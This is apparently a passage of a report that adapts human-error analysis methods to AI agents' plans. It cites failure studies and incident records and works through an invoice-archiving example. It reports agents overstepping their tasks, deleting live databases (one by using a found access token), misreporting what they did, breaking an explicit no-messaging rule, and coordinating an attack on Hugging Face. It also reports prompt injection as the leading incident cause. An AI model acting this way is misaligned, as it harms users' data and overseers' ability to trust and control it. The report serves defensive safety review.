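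For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues had four annotators label 841 errors in 148 logs of agents that searched the web or fixed software bugs. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total. That share is hard to generalise because the team gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to produce errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) also reports that TRAIL's annotators marked related errors at inconsistent places in the logs, and that some of their explanations contradict the logged text.

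Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, looked only at runs that failed, 170 of them, in retail customer service, cloud maintenance, web research and other work. Annotators marked every failure in a run and then picked out the critical one, the earliest from which the agent did not recover. Three people who labelled the same 30 runs agreed closely. Pooling the published percentages for four groups of runs gives these counts, which cover 169 of the 170:

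| Critical failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misread a tool's output | 52 | 31% |
| Agent did not follow its instructions or plan | 41 | 24% |
| Agent lacked information about what the user wanted | 21 | 12% |
| Agent invented, altered or left out information | 17 | 10% |
| Agent misunderstood the goal and made the wrong plan | 13 | 8% |
| Safety or access rule blocked the agent | 10 | 6% |
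| Connection or system failed | 8 | 5% |
| No tool existed for the job | 6 | 4% |
| Agent made an invalid tool call | 1 | 1% |

The mix of errors depends on the type of work. Missing information about the user's wishes was the deciding factor in a third of the customer service failures and in none of the web research failures.

These failures happened mostly in tests. The fullest catalogue of harm in real use comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026). They used AI agents to search for reports of incidents and to check each one against the most detailed source available. The checks led them to correct 76 of 253 records. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Two AI models then labelled the causes of the 199 incidents that qualified. One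 of the researchers read 30 of the reports and agreed with the labelled cause in all of them.

| Root cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Agent followed instructions from an untrusted source | 82 |
| Agent took a high-impact action that should have needed a confirmation or limit | 27 |
| Agent went beyond its task | 27 |
| Agent acted on the wrong target | 25 |
| Agent used a malicious or altered tool | 21 |
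| Agent broke an explicit rule | 8 |
| Agent stated false facts that someone relied on | 6 |
| Agent made an error worse while trying to recover | 2 |
| Someone talked the agent into it | 1 |

The top row is mostly prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or email and the agent treats it as an instruction. Researchers often demonstrate such attacks, but they account for only two of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. The most common cause was acting on the wrong target, which accounted for 23 of the 72.

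Neither table shows how often an agent errs at a given kind of step, because AgentRx leaves out successful runs and the incident catalogue contains only reported incidents.

### Actions

Nobody appears to have published a mapping from SHERPA's error modes to tool calls. The recorded failures come from the sources, but the readings and verdicts in the next two tables, and the matching of failures to modes, are therefore this report's judgements.

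Some of the examples come from two narrower studies. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measures how often coding agents overstep the limits of a task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving files. Of these, 44% were harmful writes, 39% were deletions and 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords.

| Code | SHERPA error mode | Reading for a tool call | Recorded example | Verdict |
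|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Operation too long/short | Command runs without a limit, or the agent stops it early | *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*: agents exhausted resources needlessly in up to 35% of coding cases | Reword |
| A2 | Operation mistimed | Step runs before something it depends on is ready | None found | Keep |
| A3 | Operation in wrong direction | Agent swaps source and destination | None found | Reword |
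| A4 | Operation too little/much | Wrong amount, or too many files or records | Wang and colleagues: a wallet agent transferred $441,000 | Keep |
| A5 | Misalign | Malformed or missing argument | Barke and colleagues: an invalid call decided one failed run in 170 | Reword |
| A6 | Right operation on wrong object | Correct command on the wrong database, folder or account | Wang and colleagues: a coding agent destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club | Keep |
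| A7 | Wrong operation on right object | Wrong command on the right target | *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*: an agent meant to fix a missing header file removed the whole set of build tools | Keep |
| A8 | Operation omitted | Planned call never runs | Barke and colleagues: skipped steps belong to a category that decided 24% of failed runs | Keep |
| A9 | Operation incomplete | Call does part of the job and ends without an error | *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*: agents overwrote source files with placeholders | Keep |
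| A10 | Wrong operation on wrong object | Covered by A6 and A7 | – | Drop |

Of SHERPA's error modes, A6 (right operation on wrong object) applies best to AI agents. The command that removed DataTalks.Club's live systems was valid and would have been harmless on a test copy. Wang and colleagues later rebuilt many of the incidents offline, each in two versions that differed only in whether they included the hazard blamed in the incident report. In the rebuilt wrong-target incidents, five models released by 2026 repeated the mistake in 17% to 21% of sessions with the hazard and in none without it.

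In SHERPA, "misalign" covers errors of physical placement, such as leaving a tin hanging over the edge of a shelf. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a malformed argument in a tool call. Such errors seem to be common but seldom serious. Formatting errors are frequent in TRAIL, yet only one of the 170 failed runs in AgentRx failed because of an invalid call. This is probably because the receiving program rejects a malformed call at once and the agent tries again, which SHERPA would class as "Immediate" recovery. A wrong amount in a valid format is not rejected this way, so a reviewer with little time should spend it on A4 and A6.

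The example for A4 may already be out of date. None of the five models repeated the $441,000 transfer, in which the trap was a token amount in the wrong unit, though Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, did. Error lists for people stay useful for decades because people change slowly, but an example from an AI agent can become outdated within a year or two, even if the error mode it illustrates still applies.

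### Checks, retrieval, communication and selection

*Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a paper on agents that investigate faults, applies the MAST categories, so it helps fill in the second-to-last row.

| Code | SHERPA error mode | Reading for a tool call | Recorded example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Check omitted | Agent never tests the result | Teams of agents tested their finished program less often than single agents (discussed below) | Keep |
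| C2 | Check incomplete | Agent tests part of the result | None found | Keep |
| C3 | Right check on wrong object | Test runs against the wrong copy | Wang and colleagues: in a rebuilt incident, agents ran tests on a live database | Keep |
| C4 | Wrong check on right object | Agent compares record counts when the contents matter | None found | Keep |
| C5 | Check mistimed | Test runs after the deletion it should have prevented | None found | Keep |
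| C6 | Wrong check on wrong object | Covered by C3 and C4 | – | Drop |
| R1 | Information not obtained | Agent does not read a file it depends on | *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*: agents acted before reading the code their task depended on | Keep |
| R2 | Wrong information obtained | Agent reads an irrelevant or outdated source | Deshpande and colleagues: agents looked for information irrelevant to the task | Keep |
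| R3 | Information retrieval incomplete | Agent reads part of a reply | Deshpande and colleagues: an agent printed the first 20 characters of a file list instead of the first 20 entries | Keep |
| I1 | Information not communicated | Message never reaches the other agent or the user | Deshpande and colleagues: an agent printed its request to a search agent instead of sending it | Keep |
| I2 | Wrong information communicated | Agent reports a false result | Wang and colleagues: a coding agent misreported what it had done | Keep |
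| I3 | Information communication incomplete | Agent hands over a task without its conditions | None found | Keep |
| S1 | Selection omitted | Agent accepts a default or guesses instead of asking | *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026): agents went ahead despite ambiguity, at a rate of 6.8% | Reword |
| S2 | Wrong selection made | Agent picks the wrong tool or option | Deshpande and colleagues: wrong choice of tool is a category of its own | Keep |

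Across the two tables, 18 modes stay as they are, four need new wording and two can be dropped. This is weaker evidence for SHERPA than it seems, because its modes are broad enough to fit almost any activity. Six of the 22 that remain have no recorded example here. They stay because a reviewer can check each one in a few seconds and the errors would be serious. For example, copying the new, empty database over the old one would ruin the server migration described earlier.

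#### Checks that nobody owns

The best evidence on checking comes from Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked both a single agent and a team of one project manager and eight coders to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. All the agents ran on the same model. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both requirements with these patients, so the agents had to decide what to sacrifice.

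With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two less capable models, it was at most five points lower. According to another model's review of the logs, the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across all five models in the study, these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap.

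The pattern was weaker in a second task, a program that recommends news articles, and all the models came from one company. The explanation for the pattern is that each coder had a module to write and no one was assigned to test the whole program. The buyer and the manager in the potassium chloride example went wrong in much the same way.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any file. For a plan that several agents will carry out, C1 therefore needs an extra question about which agent is responsible for checking the final result.

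#### Checks that do damage

SHERPA treats a check as harmless, which is true when an operator reads a gauge, because reading it does not change the pressure. But a software test can change what it tests, as one of the reconstructed incidents shows.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Wang and colleagues built two versions of this incident. In the first, a user reported a broken search function, and the natural way to confirm a repair was to run the tests. Those tests recreated a table in the live database, which wiped 1,206 records. Agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions. In the second version the tests used a temporary database, and all 15 sessions left the records intact.

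An analyst using SHERPA would classify "run the tests" as a check and go through the six checking modes. C3 is the closest match, but it would lead the analyst to expect a misleading result rather than a lost database. A reviewer should also apply the ten action modes to any check that can write, delete or send something.

### Errors to add for AI agents

By the readings above, at most 63 of the 170 failed runs in AgentRx fit one of SHERPA's modes. These are the one run with an invalid call, the 41 in which the agent did not follow its plan, and the 21 in which it lacked information. Another 82 fit none of the modes, because the agent misread a result, invented one or misunderstood the goal. Most of the rest involve obstacles outside the agent, such as a failed connection.

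Several of the older lists have an entry that would help. The matches in the middle column are again judgements.

| Error mode to add | Closest entry in an older list | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Result misread | HSE guidewords: "information incorrectly interpreted" | Barke and colleagues: decided 31% of failed runs |
| Result invented | None | Barke and colleagues: part of a category that decided 10% of failed runs |
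| Problem found but not acted on | None | Srinivasan and colleagues: more common in teams |
| Step repeated | HET: "task repeated"; HERA: "action repeated" | Cemri and colleagues: one of their fourteen modes |
| Step nobody asked for | Human error HAZOP: "as well as" | *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*: unrequested files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks |
| Goal replaced | HERA: "wrong goal" | Barke and colleagues: a misunderstood goal decided 8% of failed runs |
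| Instruction or tool from an untrusted source | None | Wang and colleagues: 103 of 199 incidents |
| Deliberate deviation | HSE guidewords: "deliberate actions"; HERA: "rule violation" | Wang and colleagues: an explicit rule broken in 8 of 199 incidents |

#### Misread and invented results

Misreading is the most important addition. In one of Barke and colleagues' examples, a shop assistant agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 kinds of T-shirt are available, although the data it received do not support that number. The agent asked for the right information and got all of it, so R1, R2 and R3 do not apply. They do not cover the misread gauge at Three Mile Island either.

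SHERPA's checking errors have the same gap. None of C1 to C6 describes an agent that runs the right test on the right object at the right time but draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* puts incorrect verification, where an agent approves a faulty result, at 9.1%.

An agent can invent a result, which differs from misreading one because there is no source to misread. In another AgentRx run, the coordinating agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, and planned its next steps around the contents. Human operators sometimes fill in a log sheet without looking at the gauge, but the older lists would classify that as an omitted check followed by false information. An agent can omit a call and continue the run as if the call had succeeded. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs by groups of agents often finish without any error signal. A reviewer can guard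 against this by asking what evidence, apart from the agent's own report, would show that a step had worked.

#### Repeated and unrequested steps

A "step repeated" error mode could produce a false alarm at every step, because agents often repeat themselves even in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repetition in 71% of one model's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Reading a file twice wastes a little time, so the mode is worth considering only where a second run would change something, such as paying an invoice.

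Unrequested steps are harder to match to a SHERPA error mode. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder. The folder contains two rubbish files, two project files and an old backup of login credentials. The user wants only the rubbish deleted but has not listed what the agent must leave alone. Wang and colleagues' category for agents that went beyond their task covers the same kind of behaviour on a larger scale, with 27 incidents.

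The person approving an AI-generated plan can strike out an extra step that appears in it, but the table has no row for a step the agent adds while working. "As well as" therefore works better as a question asked once about the whole plan than as an error mode for every step.

#### Replaced goals and untrusted instructions

An agent can pursue the wrong goal from the start, because it misunderstood the request, or switch to one partway through. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing large numbers of agents on hacking exercises. Wang and colleagues, citing the evaluation organisation METR, report that agents with an impossible task began looking for a way to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that one agent had opened, and some 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The individual steps may have been competent. HERA's "wrong goal" describes this failure better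 than any step-level mode, though the reviewer still has to know the right goal.

Untrusted instructions are a newer problem. A person who reads "transfer the money to this account" in a stranger's email may fall for it, but would rarely mistake it for an order from a manager. An agent receives the user's request and the email's contents both as text. In reconstructions of such incidents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of sessions. Malicious or altered tools led to harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, depending on the model. A reviewer needs to check for this error mode only at steps that read outside material or use somebody else's tool. In the server migration, that might be the step that copies customers' free-text notes, if the agent reads them.

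#### Deliberate deviation

An agent can break a rule unintentionally, through what would be a memory lapse in a person. Wang and colleagues describe a personal assistant agent whose user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. The agent compressed its record of the conversation to save space, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails.

Other cases look less like accidents. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first stage of the Hugging Face incident, they gave half the agents a task that required a key those agents didn't have. In one version, the instructions forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted on the message board anyway. An agent could in principle deviate less visibly, by deliberately doing a task badly and reporting it as finished.

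An outside observer would probably record such work as "operation incomplete". That would suggest the wrong remedy, as it does for an operator who skips a check to save time. The 39 agents already had the rule, so repeating it probably wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues recommend removing the shared service. The evidence doesn't settle whether an agent intends anything in the way a person does, but the separate code is useful for choosing a remedy either way.

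### HEIST's causes and conditions

Some of HEIST's psychological causes, such as "manual variability", do not apply to an agent because it has no hands. Others match only superficially. The lost instruction about the emails resembles "memory failure", but HEIST's remedies include supervision and procedures with built-in checks, which are meant for a forgetful person. A more direct remedy for the agent is to store the instruction where compression cannot remove it.

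Researchers have begun to define causes of failure suited to agents. *AgentDebug* sorts failures by where they arise: in memory, reflection, planning, action or the system around the agent. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) separates an agent that never received essential information from one that received it and failed to use it. Adding the information would help only the first agent. These causes are easier to assign after a failure, when the log is available, than before a plan has run. Even then the answer may be unreliable, since AI models that judged the same failures in *MAESTRO* disagreed about the causes.

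The six conditions in HEIST's questions transfer to AI agents better than the causes do. Embrey had to use expert judgement to rate such conditions for the chlorine tanker, because nobody can put the same operator through the same shift 15 times with one thing changed. Researchers can run almost exactly that experiment on an agent.

Missing feedback, which belongs under HEIST's "interface", has the strongest support. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call has done to the files. Wang and colleagues tested a remedy by adding a warning after each tool output. Some warnings named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would wipe the live database. These lowered harm for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm at 83% to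 98%. Stating the fact without the consequence, or repeating the rule, also failed to prevent most of the harm.

Unclear instructions come under "procedures". They were the deciding factor in 33% of the failed customer-service runs in AgentRx and 19% of the failed cloud-maintenance runs. Barke and colleagues counted these cases after the runs and did not vary the instructions, so the figures are only suggestive. *Overeager Coding Agents* has a better design for this question because it compares pairs of requests that differ only in the passage about what the agent may do.

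Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment supports "task organisation", since the same model behaved differently alone and in a team. For an AI agent, "training and experience" mostly means the choice of model. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions across all the rebuilt incidents, so the choice matters but is not decisive.

The remaining factors are time and complexity. An agent does not get tired, and none of these studies tests whether a deadline makes it commit more errors. Long tasks could plausibly have a similar effect by filling up the agent's working record, as happened with the deleted emails, but that is only one incident. A reviewer has little basis for giving an AI agent a "time stress" rating of 7 until someone varies the length of a task and counts the errors.

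## The consequence and recovery columns applied to an AI-generated plan

Besides the error mode, a SHERPA row records what the error would lead to, whether a later step could catch it, how likely and how serious it is, and what would prevent it. An approver also needs this information to decide whether a plan can run. Nobody appears to have published a SHERPA table for an AI-generated plan, so the plan and rows below are invented.

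### A plan to archive invoices

A company's billing database has become slow, and someone asks an AI agent to move old invoices to cheaper storage. The company's retention policy lets it archive invoices that are paid and more than two years old, about 40,000 in all. It has to keep every invoice and its attachments for seven years. The agent proposes eight steps:

| Step | SHERPA type | Error modes |
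|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the retention policy | Retrieval | 3 |
| 2. Select the old invoices | Selection | 2 |
| 3. Copy them to an archive | Action | 10 |
| 4. Compare counts and checksums | Checking | 6 |
| 5. Point the billing service at the archive | Action | 10 |
| 6. Test ten invoices | Checking | 6 |
| 7. Delete the originals | Action | 10 |
| 8. Report to finance | Communication | 3 |

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, so a damaged copy will almost certainly have a different code from the original.

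SHERPA's list gives 3 + 2 + 10 + 6 + 10 + 6 + 10 + 3 = 50 questions for these steps. Removing the two combined modes that add little for an agent (A10 and C6) reduces the total to 45, and including the modes added for agents, such as "result misread", raises it again.

### Eight of the rows

For this plan, an error is critical if it could make the company permanently lose a record that it has to keep.

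The analyst also needs some facts that are not in the plan. Attachments, such as signed delivery notes, are in a separate store, and deleting an invoice deletes its attachments too. The database has no undo for deletions. The software that sends payment reminders reads only the live database.

| Step | Mode | Error | Consequence | Recovery | P | Critical | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
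| 1 | R2 | Reads an old policy that allowed archiving after one year | Staff cannot amend invoices that are still in use | None | M | | State the age limit in the request |
| 2 | S2 | Selects by date alone and includes unpaid invoices | Customers stop getting reminders | None | M | | Stop if the selection contains an unpaid invoice |
| 3 | A9 | Copies the invoices without their attachments | Step 7 destroys the only attachments | Step 6 | M | ! | Include attachments in step 4 |
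| 4 | Result misread | Finds 12 invoices missing and treats the gap as harmless | Step 7 destroys the only copies of the 12 | Step 6 | M | ! | Let a program decide whether the counts match |
| 5 | A6 | Changes the setting on a test copy of the billing service | After step 7, the live service cannot find old invoices | Step 6 | M | | Read the setting back from the live service |
| 6 | C3 | Opens ten originals instead of ten archived copies | A faulty archive passes, and step 7 removes the originals | None | M | ! | Block access to the originals during the test |
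| 7 | A4 | Deletes every invoice, including recent ones that nobody copied | Recent invoices are lost | None | M | ! | Accept deletions only from a checked list |
| 8 | I2 | Reports complete success although some copies failed | Finance does not look for the missing invoices | None | M | | Generate the report from the comparison log |

Five of the eight errors have no recovery step, but only two of those five are critical. In the video-recorder table, every error without a recovery step was critical. In this plan, for example, archiving an unpaid invoice goes unnoticed but doesn't destroy anything.

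Recovery from the other three errors relies on step 6, which is a weak check. If 2% of the invoices have attachments, ten chosen at random have an 18% chance of including one, and the agent must then notice that its attachment is missing. Ten invoices chosen from 40,000 have a 0.3% chance of including one of the 12 missing ones. An approver who sees "Step 6" in the recovery column could easily think that these errors are covered. If the agent also makes the error in the sixth row and tests the originals, it will catch neither the missing attachments nor the missing invoices.

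### Step 7 removes the recovery

TRACEr's distinction between detecting an error and correcting it is useful here. During the first six steps, the company can correct nearly anything it notices, because the originals still exist. After step 7, several corrections are no longer possible:

| Error | Noticed before step 7 | Noticed after step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Attachments not copied | Copy them | Lost |
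| Twelve invoices missing | Copy them | Lost |
| Faulty archive passes the test | Repair it and copy again | Lost |
| Unpaid invoices archived | Leave them in the live database | Copy them back from the archive |
| Setting changed on the wrong service | Change the setting | Change the setting |

No single error mode at step 7 shows this problem, because the deletion does the damage even when the agent carries it out exactly as planned. An analyst can find it by checking which entries in the recovery column would still work after the deletion. There are three ways to improve the plan.

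The company could reorder the plan so that the report to finance comes before the deletion. Finance could then compare the number and total value of the archived invoices with its own ledger, which the agent did not produce. That comparison would probably reveal the 12 missing invoices.

It could also delay the deletion. If the company hides the originals from the billing service for 30 days before deleting them, the service will go through at least one monthly billing run using only the archive, which is a much harder test than opening ten invoices. The company would pay for an extra month of storage.

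Finally, it could move the approval to day 30. A person would then approve only the deletion, and could first look at the checksums, finance's reply and the billing run. None of that evidence exists on the first day, when they would otherwise approve all eight steps.

These changes help only with errors that remain correctable for a while. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, examined 30 runs in which AI agents had made mistakes while using software tools. For nine of the errors, they could establish exactly when correction became impossible. Each time it was at the erroneous action itself, rather than at a later step as it would be for the missing invoices, although the tasks were sequences of scripted requests and may have included few deletions. Another 14 errors were still correctable at the end of the run. A safeguard against an error such as deleting every invoice has to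 act before the step.

### Four states of the invoices

A TAFEI matrix shows where to put that safeguard. The invoices can be in four states, and an archive counts as "checked" only when it has passed both the comparison at step 4 and the test at step 6.

| From / to | Original only | Copied, unchecked | Copied and checked | Original deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | – | L, step 3 | – | I, route A |
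| Copied, unchecked | I, archive lost | – | L, steps 4 to 6 | I, route B |
| Copied and checked | I, archive lost | I, original changed | – | L, step 7 |
| Original deleted | – | – | – | – |

Two illegal routes lead to deletion. On route A, the agent deletes invoices it never copied, as in the seventh row of the SHERPA table. On route B, it copies the invoices but deletes the originals before the archive has passed its checks, perhaps because it misread the comparison.

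A permission rule can change both cells to dashes. The database would delete an invoice only if a separate program had recorded that the archived copy matched the original and that the test had passed. The agent must not be able to write to that record.

The matrix also shows that an invoice can return to "copied, unchecked" after the checks, which is easy to overlook. This happens if a clerk issues a credit note on an old invoice, because the archived copy is then out of date. The permission therefore has to lapse whenever an original changes.

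Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, derive similar rules with STPA. Their example is an assistant that reschedules meetings and might reveal a private medical appointment in an email to colleagues. A rule can forbid a sequence of tool calls, require it, allow it without asking the user, or make the user confirm it. Software outside the agent would check every call before it runs. A search of a formal model of the system found no sequence that broke the safety rules once they were in force. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

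Such a rule protects only what the check covers. If step 4 ignores attachments, the database will permit a deletion that destroys them. The rule also has to apply to every way of reaching the data, as customers of a hosting company learned in 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the database. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

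Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the hosting company Railway's version of events. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to send Railway a delete command directly. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the direct command took effect immediately.

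A SHERPA table for the agent's plan would not have listed this error, because the plan included no deletion. A TAFEI matrix might have included it, because the analyst would have had to ask whether the system allowed a move to "deleted", whatever the agent intended.

The recovery column was also hard to fill in correctly. For a deletion through the dashboard, the entry was "undo within 48 hours". For the direct command it looked like "None", and Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a storage volume deletes all its backups. But Railway also kept off-site backups in case of disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway first suggested it could not recover the data, then restored them, apparently in full. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those sent by direct command.

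The Replit deletion of July 2025 caused similar confusion. The user, Jason Lemkin, wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone. He then found that the rollback worked. The Stack points out that the product's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. An agent's statement about recovery is therefore poor evidence for the recovery column.

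An entry based on that guide would soon have been out of date. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced that the company was separating development databases from live ones (Fortune, 2025). According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint never changes the live database, which needs a different kind of restore. An analyst who copied "roll back to the last checkpoint" from an old table would now have the wrong procedure for the live database.

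### Consequences outside the plan

A reviewer who has only the eight steps cannot fill in the consequence column properly. The invoice plan does not show that the reminder software ignores archived invoices, or that deleting an invoice also deletes its attachments. The tool names help little, because an action such as "close tab" has different consequences depending on the browser and the web page. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it. Chromium and Firefox recovered the text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a more elaborate editor.

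The reviewer needs a list of everything that reads or writes the data, and a way to record what is still unknown. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) offers a possible format. Before a robot gets a plan, a language model fills in a 12-cell hazard table that covers four kinds of hazard at three levels of information. At the first level the model considers only the task, and it adds the surroundings and the user at later levels. The output lists unknowns as well as hazards. For the invoice plan, one unknown would be which other programs use the database, and someone would have to find that out before the consequence column is complete.

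### What counts as recovery

For an AI-generated plan, a step number in the recovery column is not enough. The analyst also has to establish how completely someone could undo the error. Waghmare and Sufi sort the actions of AI agents into five classes. The policies in this table are theirs, slightly shortened, and the examples come from the invoice plan:

| Class | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
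| R0, no effect | Agent acts | Step 1 |
| R1, restorable | Agent acts and tells someone | Step 5, if the old setting is on record |
| R2, compensable | Agent asks, or uses an agreed budget | Step 3, if removing a bad copy costs a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Agent asks every time | Step 7, if only the hosting company can restore the data |
| R4, irreversible | Agent never acts alone | Step 7, if no other copy exists |

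An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Hiding the originals for 30 days would keep step 7 in R1 until the period ended.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools this way and put 115 of the 203 that change something in R4. These are draft ratings. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI model's help, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. A reviewer can use the classes to structure the question, but should not answer it by looking up the tool's rating.

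#### Undo that destroys later work

Restoring an earlier state can itself cause a loss. Waghmare and Sufi ran eight tests in which an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the copy saved before the agent's edit was then restored. This erased the later edit in all eight. A more careful procedure removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for a person to sort out when both edits were on the same line.

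If the company discovered the missing invoices on Friday and restored Monday's database, it would lose four days of new invoices. "Restore from backup" is therefore incomplete as an entry in the recovery column. The entry should identify which backup copy to use and say to restore only the missing records from it.

The analyst also has to distinguish the agent's memory from the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats an agent's record of its work as something software can always roll back, and the outside world as only partly reversible. If someone rolled back the record to before step 7 but left the database alone, the agent would continue as if the originals still existed. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together. Few systems can do even part of this, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest of the capabilities it covers. Undoing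 effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, is rarer still.

#### Leaving the repair to the agent

Dokme and colleagues tested whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes, as a plan's author might hope. They took 129 errors that agents had made by themselves, restored the situation just after each one, and had other models continue. The models received either no help or one of three kinds: a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of the error, or a repair plan.

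The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of the recoveries without help and 27% with a repair plan. Some errors were impossible to fix, but even on those with a known fix, the best rate was 54%. Hints made little difference. On telecom and banking tasks, the 12 models corrected 9 errors in 455 runs without help, 11 when given a notice, 14 when given the error's location, and 54 when given a repair plan.

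For an AI agent, "Step 4" is too short an entry in the recovery column. The analyst should write out the repair before the plan runs, because an agent that knows something has gone wrong seldom corrects it. Even written instructions may not be enough after a deletion. In one set of tasks, ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were given a repair plan but restored a deleted record in only 2 of 60 runs.

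A successful result is weak evidence that nothing went wrong earlier. In the same set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed their final test still contained the original error, in some cases a duplicate payment. Agents also often fail to report such errors. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol reported the error to the user in 74% of its telecom and banking runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. The report to finance at step 8 should therefore come from the comparison log.

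*When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recover from a substantial share of their errors, typically within two steps. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), however, reports an average recovery rate below 1% in one setting for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The difference may lie in what the agents had to recover from. After a failed command, an agent gets an error message and can try something else, but to restore an earlier state it needs information about that state.

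Software might be able to draft the recovery column. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that, before a tool call runs, looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. Someone would still have to try the sequence on a copy of the database, because Waghmare and Sufi found that even a documented undo can fail to restore everything. In the version-control program Git, the usual way to reverse a commit (a saved set of changes) restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge.

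### Probability without a failure record

All eight rows of the invoice table have the same probability, M, because agents have made each kind of error before. Nobody knows how often these errors occur in a task like this one, so rating any of them H would be a guess. The probability column therefore does not help an approver decide which rows to read first.

Large collections of failures do not solve this. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on 397 failure records from the literature and 1,196 episodes from the code-sharing site GitHub. These are useful for finding error modes, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs that went well. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) attempts a calculation, but experts assigned the values it uses, and replacing those values with measurements remains future work.

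A company could collect its own record by rehearsing the first six steps on a copy of the database, but it would need many rehearsals to show that serious errors are rare. An agent that made a serious error in 18% of rehearsals would still have about a 5% chance of completing 15 without one, and an agent with a 3% error rate would have about the same chance of completing 100.

The record may also become useless when the company changes models. On the same 75 errors, with the same repair plans, GPT-5.4-mini corrected 19% and GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43%. A newer model may make fewer errors or different ones, and the company can't tell which from the old rates. Until it has records for the model it is using, it should probably leave the probability column blank and sort the rows by criticality and recovery.

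### A threshold for criticality

Criticality is easier to reuse, because it depends on which losses the company considers unacceptable and does not change with the model. But the threshold must be worded carefully. "Permanently lose a record" leaves out the unpaid invoices, even though the company might go months without its money. It also leaves out disclosure. If the agent copied 40,000 invoices to an archive that anyone on the internet could read, the company would lose no records, so the error would not count as critical.

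*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) sets severity levels in advance for attacks on agents that use office software. The level depends on whether the action is reversible, how far its effects reach and whether it involves special access rights. Deleting a file is level 3, and sharing one with others is level 5. A company archiving invoices could adopt a similar rule and count both permanent loss and disclosure to outsiders as critical. It should set the rule before anyone sees the table, because an analyst who wants the plan to go ahead could otherwise adjust the threshold.

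A fixed threshold can greatly reduce the number of findings people have to read. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapted FMEA to the findings of software that monitors an agent system for auditing, using four severity levels from an American military standard. Its rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automatic tracking.

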